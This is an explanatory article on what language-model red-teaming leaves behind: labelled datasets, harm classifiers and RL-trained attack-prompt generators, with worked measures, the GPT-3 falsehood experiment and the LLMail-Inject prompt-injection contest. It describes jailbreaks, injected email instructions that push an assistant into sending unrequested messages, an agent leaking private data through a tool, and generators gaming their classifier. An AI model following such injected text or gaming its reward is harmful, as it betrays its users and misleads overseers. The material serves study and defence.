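# Reusable outputs of language model red-teaming: labelled datasets, harm classifiers and adversarial prompt generators

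## What red-teaming is and what it can leave behind

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave, by or for the people responsible for that system. The name comes from military planning. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using it by the 1960s for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security adopted the practice, and developers of language models took it up around 2022. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, receives a text called the prompt and produces another called the output. The red team is the people or programs that search for prompts that lead to bad outputs, and the target model is the model they attack. In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed that one language model could write the test prompts for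 another.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a flaw, so each programme has to decide this in a harm policy, the written rules for which outputs are failures. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-team datasets. They argue that testers construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it as a fixed property. These choices can cause practical problems even if one doesn't fully accept that argument. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined ten test prompts that an earlier study had filed under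 political activities forbidden by OpenAI. That study had reported attacks succeeding more than 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under OpenAI's actual policy, one of the ten prompts would clearly lead to a violation if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The reported success rate therefore did not measure how often the models broke OpenAI's rules.

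Two kinds of attack come up constantly. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its rules forbid; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers instructions for building weapons as an example of what the attacker is after. Here the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection the attacker may never talk to the model at all. They hide instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows those instead of doing its user's task. (NIST's full name for this is indirect prompt injection, because its broader term also covers a user who types the instructions in directly.)

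Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools to send messages, run code or change files. An agent can fail through its actions even when nothing is wrong with its text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while sending private data out through a tool. A red team that reads only the answer will miss this failure. A harm policy for agents therefore has to cover actions, and the red team has to record them.

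### Why a list of successful attacks is a weak result

The simplest output of a red team is a list of prompts that made the model fail. Such a list is useful as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", because it shows that a failure can happen, including failures nobody had thought to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. This failure needs fixing even if nobody has measured how often it happens.

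The list has three weaknesses as a basis for later work. The first is that it belongs to one version of one model. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version may be obsolete once the developer improves the model or adds safeguards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system which passes at launch may also fail after a model upgrade. It recommends turning every attack found into an automatic test that each new release must pass. This is sensible and takes little effort, and it catches old faults that return, but it can't catch faults that were never on the list.

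The list also doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Forty successful attacks might come from fifty tries or from fifty thousand, and the first model would be much easier to attack. The mix of attacks doesn't show where the model is weakest either, because red teams focus on areas where they succeed easily. Feffer and colleagues describe testers on a time limit who kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and left other areas alone.

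A developer who blocks forty prompts has blocked only those wordings, and the same request can be phrased in many other ways. *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (Anthropic, 2024) describes how experts first work out by hand which inputs elicit a harm, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations. An attacker can use the same method to vary any prompt the developer failed to block.

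Outsiders often do not even get a list of what the red team found. Feffer and colleagues looked at six public red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies. The organisers shared specific examples of harmful behaviour from half of the exercises and released the full set of 38,961 attacks from one. In many cases, Feffer and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had adequately fixed the problems found.

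### Three outputs and how each feeds the next

A programme can also leave behind the three end products that *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) names: a labelled dataset, a harm classifier and an adversarial prompt generator. The dataset records prompts and model outputs, each marked according to the harm policy. The classifier is a model that scores whether an output, or in some uses a request, breaks that policy. The generator is a model or search procedure that produces new attack prompts on demand.

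An invented example shows how these outputs connect. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, stock and delivery. The only rule in its harm policy is that the chatbot must not tell a customer how much of a prescription medicine to take. The red team collects 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, some from ordinary use and some from its own attempts to make the chatbot break the rule. Pharmacists then label each answer according to whether it breaks the rule, and the 1,000 labelled answers form the labelled dataset. Fifty of them break the rule.

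Labelling by pharmacists is slow and expensive, so the team next trains a small model, the harm classifier, on their labels. It gives each new answer a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for answers that more closely resemble those the pharmacists marked as failures. It can score a million answers overnight.

That speed makes the generator possible. The team has another language model write questions for the chatbot, and the classifier scores the chatbot's answers. Each score is used as the question-writing model's reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the model writes more of the questions that draw out high-scoring answers. After thousands of rounds, it can produce new attacks on demand, many of them worded in ways no pharmacist would have thought of.

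The team then draws 500 new questions from the generator and sends the chatbot's answers to the pharmacists. Suppose 300 of the answers state a dose and the other 200 give only pack sizes and prices. The classifier wrongly flagged those 200 because it was reacting to any number next to the name of a medicine, and training had rewarded the generator for questions that triggered this error. The team retrains the classifier with the 500 new labels, which include 200 examples of the error and 300 chatbot failures of kinds that were rare or absent in the first thousand. The retrained classifier then provides a better reward for training the next generator.

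Faults pass along the same links. If the pharmacists never agreed whether quoting the leaflet in the box counts as telling a customer what to take, their labels will be inconsistent on that point, the classifier's scores will be unreliable there, and the generator may well end up producing mainly questions about the leaflet. An hour spent on the wording of the harm policy at the start can prevent a training run aimed at the wrong target.

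### The filter argument

Casper and colleagues argue that the pharmacy would gain little from a red team if it could buy a good dose-detecting classifier off the shelf. It could run the classifier over the training data and delete what it flags, or run it over every output and withhold what it flags. No failure that the classifier recognises would then reach a user, whatever the prompt was. A red team that used the same classifier as its judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded, would have nothing left to find, because the filter would already have stopped everything the judge counts as a success. On this view, red-teaming adds most where nobody can yet recognise the failures automatically, and much of the work is building a way to recognise them. Casper and colleagues reviewed earlier red-teaming research and found that researchers rarely compared their results with a simple filter.

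The reasoning is sound if the classifier is accurate and takes little compute to run. In one of their own experiments, Casper and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic text. On held-out sentences, the classifiers correctly labelled more than 99% of the nontoxic ones and 76% of the toxic ones. Used as a filter, they would let through roughly a quarter of the toxic sentences, even though nobody had designed those sentences to fool them. Red-teaming can also find what an existing filter misses. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers working on OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a category of prompts that got past the existing defences against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment.

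According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, removing harmful material from training data can reduce complex risks, such as advice linked to weapons, but it does little about ordinary offensive text because the datasets are too large to clean. An output filter that checks only text will also miss harmful actions an agent takes through its tools.

Once a filter exists, the red team attacks the model and the filter together. It needs a judge that is better than the filter, such as human labellers or a slower classifier that uses more compute. Each miss it finds is a labelled example that the filter gets wrong, which is about the most useful kind to add to the filter's training data. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, to limit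 the damage when a single safeguard fails. The filter argument therefore supports building a filter first, but it is a poor reason to leave the filtered system untested.

### The measures

How far to trust a filter, a judge or a reported attack depends on a few measures, which two examples from the pharmacy illustrate. In the first, the red team picks 20 goals, each a thing the chatbot should not reveal, and makes ten attempts at each, or 200 in all. Twelve attempts succeed, and together they achieve eight of the goals. In the second, the team runs its classifier on 1,000 new answers, 50 of which are harmful. The classifier flags 60 answers, 40 of them correctly. Two pharmacists also label the same 1,000 answers separately. They agree on 94% of them, and each marks 5% as harmful.

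| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR), per attempt | successful attempts ÷ all attempts | 12 ÷ 200 = 6% |
| Attack success rate (ASR), per goal | goals achieved ÷ all goals | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
| Precision | harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% |
| Recall | harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items | 20 ÷ 950 = 2.1% |
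| Kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37 |

Kappa measures how far labellers' agreement goes from the level expected by chance towards perfect agreement. Two people who each marked 5% of answers as harmful at random would still agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905), because both would mark nearly everything harmless. At those rates, 94% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.37. Failures are rare in most red-team data, so raw agreement nearly always overstates how consistent the labellers are.

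Precision also depends on how rare harmful items are, so a precision figure means little without the share of harmful items in the data behind it. Suppose the pharmacy moves the same classifier to live traffic, where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same. Among 100,000 answers, it catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 2,100 others. Precision drops from 67% to under 4%.

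ASR is the number that papers and companies quote most, and the easiest to misread. Chouldechova and colleagues note that, despite its name, it usually counts the goals an attacker achieves rather than the individual attempts that succeed, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts per goal. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. One study they examined reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat, but the rival had one answer per goal and the new method had 392. With 392 attempts, a method that succeeds on one attempt in a hundred will achieve the goal with probability 0.98, so the two figures can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat with plain harmful requests and no jailbreak.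 Allowing 50 samples per request at a setting that makes outputs more random, they got an ASR of 0.83 per goal. An ASR is close to useless without the number of attempts. Help Net Security's figure, that prompt-injection attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts, is more useful because it includes that number.

The judge's own errors enter the figure too. If the true success rate is *α*, then for one try per goal Chouldechova and colleagues give

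expected ASR = recall × *α* + false positive rate × (1 − *α*).

Suppose two target models both truly fail half the time, and a judge is right on 80% of the outputs of each. If the judge's recall and false positive rate are 0.90 and 0.30 on the first model, the measured ASR will average 0.60. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, it will average 0.46. The second model looks safer only because of the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from a jailbreaking study, in which the judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. Anyone who compares models by ASR should therefore measure the judge's recall and false positive rate on each model separately.

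## A complete small example: finding false statements in GPT-3

In 2023, Casper and colleagues took a real model through the same stages as the invented pharmacy chatbot and ended up with all three outputs. They tried to make text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, produce false statements. They started with no definition of a false statement, no classifier to detect one and no attack prompts. The model is long obsolete, but the experiment is still worth studying because the team published enough figures to check each stage and ran two controls that went wrong in instructive ways.

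### Explore: a varied sample of outputs

The team first needed sentences that could be true or false. Without a prompt, text-davinci-002 rarely wrote any, so they gave it eight short openings, such as "A weird fact:", and sampled what followed. They also trained a small classifier to tell the model's ordinary sentences from the true-or-false claims in CREAK, an existing dataset, and discarded the 15% of sentences it rated least like those claims. They used simple rules to remove other unsuitable text, such as sentences with pronouns, which often make no sense out of context.

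This stage produced 80,000 sentences, too many to label. A random quarter of them would have consisted mostly of whatever the model writes most often, so the team sampled for diversity instead. A separate text encoder turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sentences. K-means clustering then sorted the embeddings into groups. The method places K centre points among the embeddings, assigns each sentence to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. In doing so it reduces the total squared distance

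Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of sentence i and μ(i) is the centre nearest to it. In a companion experiment on the smaller GPT-2, the team made 100 clusters and drew 200 sentences from each. They used the same kind of sampling to get 20,000 sentences from GPT-3.

Drawing the same number of sentences from each cluster gives rare kinds of output a much better chance of reaching a labeller. If that number is 200, a cluster of 4,000 similar sentences contributes 5% of its members, and a cluster of 250 contributes 80%. But the sample no longer reflects how often the model writes each kind of sentence. If a fifth of the sample is false, it doesn't follow that a fifth of the model's factual claims are false. To estimate that rate, a red team needs to record the cluster sizes and weight each label accordingly.

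### Establish: 20,000 statements and a third label

Casper and colleagues looked only for obvious falsehoods. They hired contractors through a labelling company, SurgeAI, and kept those who answered six test questions correctly. Two contractors independently judged whether a typical person would know each statement to be true or false, regardless of what the contractors themselves knew.

Earlier datasets of claims had used only the labels "true" and "false", but many of GPT-3's sentences fitted neither. "Rainforests are amazing places", for example, is an opinion. Other sentences were vague or ungrammatical, or referred to something the reader couldn't identify. Some were checkable but obscure, such as the instructions' example that the bumblebee bat is the world's smallest mammal. With only two labels, contractors would have had to guess, and the classifier would have been trained on their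 guesses. The team added a third label, "neither", and combined each pair of labels as follows.

| The two contractors' labels | Final label | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Both true, or one true and one neither | True by common knowledge | 60% |
| Both false, or one false and one neither | False by common knowledge | 22% |
| Both neither, or one true and one false | Neither | 18% |

The team released the resulting dataset, CommonClaim, with both labels for every statement. The labels record common belief, which is not always true. The claim that camels store water in their humps was labelled "true" because the misconception is widespread. The correct claim that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived was labelled "neither" because too few people know it. The team describes its target as dishonest text, but the labels can't establish dishonesty either, since a model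 may produce a falsehood without representing it as false.

The two contractors gave the same label to 60.5% of the statements. One chose true and the other false for 11.7%. The combination rule labels these conflicts "neither", and they make up about two thirds of that class. Only a minority of the class are statements that both contractors considered unsuitable for a true-or-false label. The contractors' kappa depends on how their agreements divide between true and false, but the published totals limit it to roughly 0.26 to 0.36, which is low for labels meant to capture common knowledge.

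Later work also suggests that CommonClaim has flaws. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used 4,450 of its statements, without the "neither" class, to study how models represent truth internally, and listed it among the datasets whose statements are sometimes ambiguous or malformed. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked several models to judge the same kind of subset truthfully. All six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters scored 77% to 79%. Going from the 8-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama 3.1 added about one percentage point on CommonClaim, but almost 19 points on another collection of factual statements. If the models' knowledge were the main limit, the larger one should have gained more on CommonClaim. The scores are probably limited by plain labelling errors and by labels that reflect popular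 misconceptions, which a well-informed model would contradict.

### The classifier and two cheaper substitutes

The team trained five copies of a text classifier on the human labels and used them together. On held-out statements, the classifiers were right on average for 90% of those labelled true, 44% of those labelled false and 19% of those labelled neither (the recall for each class). If the held-out statements had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, overall accuracy was about 67%, compared with 60% for always answering "true".

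Casper and colleagues argue that the classifier's accuracy is unimportant when it is used for red-teaming, as long as it gives the generator a suitable reward signal. Their two controls help to test that view.

For the first control, they had ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5-turbo version) label the same 20,000 statements. The rounded shares were as follows.

| Human label | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: false | ChatGPT: neither | Total |
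|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 38% | 6% | 17% | 60% |
| False | 5% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Total | 48% | 14% | 38% | |

Observed agreement, the sum of the diagonal, is 38 + 6 + 10 = 54%. Chance agreement, calculated from the totals, is 0.60 × 0.48 + 0.22 × 0.14 + 0.18 × 0.38, or about 39%. Kappa is (0.54 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39), about 0.25. Measured against the human labels, ChatGPT found 27% of the false statements (6 of 22), and 43% of the statements it called false were false (6 of 14).

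The comparison behind ChatGPT's poor result as a labeller was uneven. The contractors had definitions, worked examples and a screening test, while ChatGPT got a one-sentence question and an instruction not to explain its answer. The contractors also didn't agree with each other very well. The result is a reason to check a model's labels against human ones before using them, but it is weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full instructions.

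For the second control, the team trained classifiers on 11,547 claims from CREAK, about half of them false, and used no outputs from the target model. Crowdworkers had written the claims about topics with Wikipedia entries. CREAK's creators described the claims as common knowledge, but Casper and colleagues found many that a typical adult wouldn't know.

### Exploit: training the generator

The generator was GPT-2-large, a small language model. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, as in the pharmacy example, but added a second part to the reward to encourage variety. In outline, the reward for each prompt was

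reward = classifier's score for the completion + λ × distance of the prompt from the others in the batch.

The completion is the text that text-davinci-002 generated to continue the prompt. The distance is based on the cosine distance between the prompts' embeddings, which is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction. The weight λ sets how much variety counts relative to success. The team trained two generators for each source of labels.

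| Source of labels | Held-out accuracy by class | Explore sample classed as false | Attack completions classed as false | Content of the completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | True 90%, false 44%, neither 19% | 30% | 74% | Political, often garbled, some misinformation |
| ChatGPT | True 87%, false 63%, neither 58% | 17% | 76% | Violent text or code-like nonsense |
| CREAK | True 78%, false 75% | 61% | 95% | Abusive and violent text |

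Each classifier scored the completions from its own generators, and the CREAK generators scored far higher than the others. Yet the team saw no tendency towards falsehood in the completions from either control. The CREAK generators had found text that their classifier wrongly labelled as false claims. The classifier trained on CommonClaim did not label examples of this text as false when the team tested it on them.

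The CREAK classifier's weakness was visible before any generator existed. It classed 61% of the Explore sample as false, while the contractors had labelled only 22% false, so its precision was at most 36% even if it caught every false statement. The classifier trained on human labels also flagged too much, but it classed only 30% of the sample as false, so its precision was at most 73%. Anyone considering a ready-made classifier can make the same comparison on a few hundred labelled outputs from the target model before starting a training run.

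The comparison with CREAK can't establish that human labels made the difference, because CREAK differed from CommonClaim in other ways too. People wrote its sentences, it had no "neither" label, and false claims were far more common in it. The ChatGPT run is a better comparison because it used the same statements and label set as CommonClaim. Even there, the evidence is limited to two generators per condition, and the researchers judged the completions themselves.

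When the team removed the diversity term, the GPT-3 generator suffered mode collapse, and 61 of 100 sampled prompts were the same string, made up largely of politicians' names. In the GPT-2 experiment, the generator without the term repeated two common words and drew out no toxic completions. The term prevented these extremes, but the GPT-3 prompts still dealt mainly with Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama, often in nearly the same words. Later papers, including *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee et al., 2025), proposed other remedies.

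### What the 74% measures

The main result is that the share of completions classed as false rose from 30% to 74%. The 74% comes from the same classifier that rewarded the generator, and no human labelled the attack completions. The figure therefore measures how well the generator learned to elicit completions that the classifier labels false. The CREAK run reached 95% on the same kind of measure without eliciting recognisable falsehoods.

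According to the formula for a judge's errors, the share of completions that a classifier flags is a weighted average of its recall and its false positive rate. An average can't be higher than the larger of the two, so at least one of these rates was 74% or more on the attack completions, although recall on held-out statements had been only 44%. Either the classifier recognised falsehoods much better in the attack completions than in the held-out statements, or it flagged most of the completions that weren't false.

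The completions give some reason to suspect the second. Casper and colleagues print ten from this run, and most are fragments or garbled. They had instructed contractors to mark ungrammatical text as "neither", the class that the classifier recognised only 19% of the time. The 30% baseline came from sentences that the team had filtered to keep those that looked like factual claims, so the two percentages also describe different kinds of text.

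The political theme emerged even though the training data contained hardly any politics. Among the statements labelled false, the team found none about Republicans or Congress and one each about Democrats and Obama. They take this as a sign that the classifier had generalised, and had learned to recognise that the target model's political completions were often disinformation. It could equally mean that the training data had not corrected the classifier's errors on politics, and that the generator had exploited those errors. Some of the completions did contain political misinformation, so the attack worked at least some of the time, but how often is unknown.

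The companion experiment on GPT-2 gives better evidence that the method can work. The team used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers, trained new classifiers on its labels, and used the new classifiers to reward the generator. They then scored the results with the original classifier, counting a sentence as toxic if it received a probability of just 0.1 or more. The share of toxic outputs rose from under 1% without prompts to an average of 31% with the generator's prompts. Since the original classifier hadn't supplied the reward, the generator couldn't directly exploit its errors, though the new classifiers may have inherited some of them. The prompts were mostly about men, women, homosexuality and the police, so part of the rise may come from the subjects alone. Ordinary questions on the same topics would have been a fairer baseline than unprompted text.

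### Does accuracy matter for a reward?

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied which properties of a reward model, the scoring model used to train chat assistants, make the training work. Part of their answer supports Casper and colleagues. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the trained model is likely to write, training is slow, even when the ranking of those outputs is perfect. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores for each prompt at the start of training. In their experiments, training was slower with a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance than with less accurate ones whose scores were more spread out.

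Other results from Razin and colleagues suggest that accuracy does matter. One public reward model had the highest variance of those they compared and produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, those gains did not carry over to the score they used as a proxy for the truth. It also mattered which outputs they used to measure accuracy. A reward model trained only on outputs from outside sources correctly ranked 76% of pairs from those sources, but only 59% of pairs written by the model being trained. Reward models with this profile worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the trained model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

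They trained assistants rather than attackers and used another reward model as the ground truth, so the parallel with the GPT-3 experiment is imperfect, but it still fits well. The CREAK classifiers were right on 75% of CREAK's false claims, compared with 44% for the classifiers trained on CommonClaim, but the CommonClaim statements came from the target model itself. As Casper and colleagues thought, held-out accuracy was a poor guide to which classifier would produce a useful generator. That may not hold for accuracy on the text that the generator elicits, which they didn't measure.

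The team could have measured the share of falsehoods among the attack completions at little extra cost. It had already paid for 40,000 labels, and labelling 200 randomly chosen completions twice each would have added 1% to that number. If the true share was near 74%, this sample would have estimated it to within about six percentage points. Mixing in Explore sentences and completions from the control runs, without telling the labellers which was which, would have tested all three classifiers on equal terms.

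Nobody can now repeat the attack to fill the gap. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down text-davinci-002 on 4 January 2024, less than a year after the experiment, and scheduled GPT-3.5-turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The 20,000 labelled statements remain usable because the team stored the outputs. If a red team stores only its prompts, nobody can relabel the results once the target model is gone.

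## Collecting attacks and recording them so that others can use them

Unlike the GPT-3 team, which sampled ordinary outputs, most red teams collect attacks. How much others can do with the results depends on who wrote the attacks and what the red team recorded about each one.

### Where attacks come from

| Source | Cost | Realism | Coverage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | About $1.50 an attack in wages | Real people, but with no stake in the harm | Everyday harms, little that needs expertise | Pay per task rewards quick, repetitive attacks |
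| Experts | High hourly rates, few people | High within their field | Deep but narrow | Their own specialisms |
| Public competitions | Cents an attempt in prizes, plus the platform | Persistent attackers in an artificial setting | Many attempts at a few set goals | Effort follows the prizes, and a few skilled entrants dominate |
| Model-written prompts | Computing time and some review | Varies, needs checking | As broad as the instructions | The writing model's habits |
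| Real use | Collecting and screening logs | Highest | Only what users already try | Whatever filter finds the attacks |

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers' wages to collect 38,961 attacks. They estimate that engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a three-week contest that offered $40,000 in prizes and drew about 272,000 attempts from 464 people. The prizes came to about 15 cents an attempt, not counting the cost of building 41 scenarios and running 13 models. Only 8,648 attempts succeeded, so each success cost about $4.60 in prizes.

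Experts are most useful when only an expert can tell whether an attack worked. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that crowdworkers who asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs could judge the answers. An undated report by Scale, a data-labelling company, found that generalist red teamers had the highest success rate, at 80%, while experts produced the most harmful attacks. The experts had started from successful attacks by generalists and automated methods, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they would find alone. It does suggest starting with a cheap, broad search and bringing in experts afterwards.

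Users devise attacks that no red-teaming organiser thought to ask for. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues collected forum discussions in which users explained how to "tame" a social chatbot. Another used OpenAI's moderation tool to find suspicious prompts in existing conversations, then kept those whose answers a second classifier marked as harmful. This second method collects real attacks, but only of kinds that the two classifiers already recognise.

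### Recipes for model-written test sets

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for teams whose product no existing dataset fits. A language model first lists harmful topics, text types and regions of the world. The team edits these lists and decides how many prompts it wants for each entry. The model then combines a topic, a text type and a region into a prompt, and explains how the prompt fits each of them. Finally, the team reviews the set. Each prompt is already labelled with its topic, text type and region, so the team can check coverage without paying for more labels.

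In their demonstration, they skipped the editing and got 3,269 prompts. They checked 120 by hand and judged 92.5% of them good enough for testing. They also searched for words from the topic list and found 0.38 matches per prompt, compared with 0.03 in the crowdworkers' attacks. The words came from the recipe's own lists, so a higher match rate was almost certain. Still, the result shows that an old dataset may cover little of what a new product needs tested. The unedited prompts were also unbalanced, with five regions accounting for 53% of all region mentions.

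In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) use a model to retrieve reports from a database of AI incidents and write safety prompts based on the harms described. Automatic checks discard prompts that are off topic, unsupported by the source report or below a quality threshold. A panel of small models answers the remaining prompts, and the results guide the next round of writing. The final selection removes near-duplicates and favours prompts on which models disagree, because a prompt that every model refuses doesn't help to rank them. The resulting set is useful for comparing models, but it can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

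The ranking of models on the new prompts agreed fairly well with their ranking on seven older tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family answered 93.8% of the new prompts safely and the largest 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.1 on the older tests.

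### An early public dataset and its second life

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected the 38,961 attacks, each a conversation, between November 2021 and June 2022. They asked 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly on topics the workers chose. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and gave the team training data for a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the workers used their own judgment of what counted as harmful.

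The workers faced 12 model configurations, four types in three sizes, without knowing which. Nearly half of the conversations (17,739) were with a single configuration, because the preference model needed them for training, so an average over the whole dataset largely describes that one model. About 50 workers wrote 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused one template again and again, which makes sense for people paid by the task. Nobody tried to get harmful code, and the data lack one class of attack that the team knew from its own informal testing.

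Each worker rated the success of their own attack from 0 to 4, and about 35% of the attacks counted as successful on these ratings. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when it also left out the attacker's rating. The finer scale seems to have caused much of the disagreement, and attackers may also judge their own work differently from other people.

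The choice of label affected one of the main findings. Larger assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were harder to attack according to the preference model's scores, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The preference model had also supplied the reward for training those assistants, so their good scores were partly a result of that training.

Reading harmful conversations can also hurt reviewers. The team let them preview and skip conversations, and paid them at least $20 an hour however much they completed. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average score for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

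Anthropic published the conversations in August 2022, after removing those that appeared to contain personal information. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues later included them in *HELM Safety* as one of five benchmarks on which they ran 24 models, so that developers' safety results could be compared on equal terms. Before that, full results on this dataset were public for only three of the 24 models, all from Anthropic. In HELM Safety, each model is given prompts from the conversations, and a language model scores its answers. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue, lists 995 items and 81 models for a later version of the leaderboard. It marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models.

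This kind of reuse keeps little of the original record. The ratings describe the replies of the 2022 models, so they can't be used to score a new model. A worker's second message responded to a reply that the new model never gave. Whoever reuses the prompts also decides what the score means. aiXamine's *Anthropic Red Team*, another benchmark with the same name and source, has GPT-4o grade each answer and counts anything short of completely harmless as unsafe, including an answer that poses no harm but has slightly toxic wording.

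### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public prompt-injection contest whose organisers recorded much more about each attempt. Participants emailed a simulated email assistant to try to make it send a message that its user had not asked for. They knew how the defences worked but couldn't see the assistant's output. After each attempt, they learned which stages it had passed.

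The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 attempts against 40 combinations of target model, defence and email setting. Most combinations included a detector that tried to flag attacks.

| Stage reached | Not flagged | Flagged by a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant received the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Message had the right recipient | 6,100 | 28,600 |
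| Message also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded outright. Another 21,400 met every condition except evading the detector, and a record of only final outcomes would have listed them as failures. The tool was called in 19% of flagged attempts and only 4% of the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between staying hidden and achieving the goal. That is plausible, but the unflagged attempts include some on combinations that had no detector and where one of the two target models was almost impossible to attack, so the real trade-off may be smaller.

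For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist for paraphrases of earlier attacks. The two phases together had 839 participants, 461,640 attempts and 208,095 unique prompts. Nobody beat the stronger of the two target models, GPT-4o-mini, when all the defences were active. The organisers changed too many things at once to show which change helped. The attacks had also changed, and the original text classifier caught 60% of first-phase attacks that triggered the tool but only 43% of those from the second phase.

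The released records contain the email, phase, time, an anonymous team number and a flag for each stage. They also contain a code that identifies the target model, defence and email setting. These fields let later users select subsets of different difficulty.

| Subset | Prompts | Contents | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 29,000 | Triggered the email tool, flagged or not | Training classifiers |
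| Evasive | 3,000 | Triggered the tool and evaded the defences | Stress-testing new defences |
| Phase 2 | 3,700 | Attacks from the second phase | Testing against more refined attacks |
| Annotated | 130,000 | Carry a language model's label for the kind of attack | Analysing failures |

After the contest, the organisers replayed the attacks on models that had not taken part, counting an attack as successful if it triggered the tool. The ASR per prompt was 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 22% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. It was 32% for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, whose ASR had been under 5% on older benchmarks built from a few templates. These percentages aren't comparable with the contest's own rate of under 1%, because success in the contest also required evading the defences. They do show that template-based tests had overstated how robust these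 models were.

Some of the attacks also worked outside email: when the organisers gave the same prompts to GPT-4o acting as a coding assistant, 37% succeeded. They also had GPT-5.4 summarise the successful second-phase attacks into general strategies and write 500 new prompts from the summary. Ninety of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2, although nobody had refined them against either model.

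### A record that others can use

Both datasets are most useful where their records are most detailed. A record that supports relabelling, replay and training needs at least ten fields.

| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
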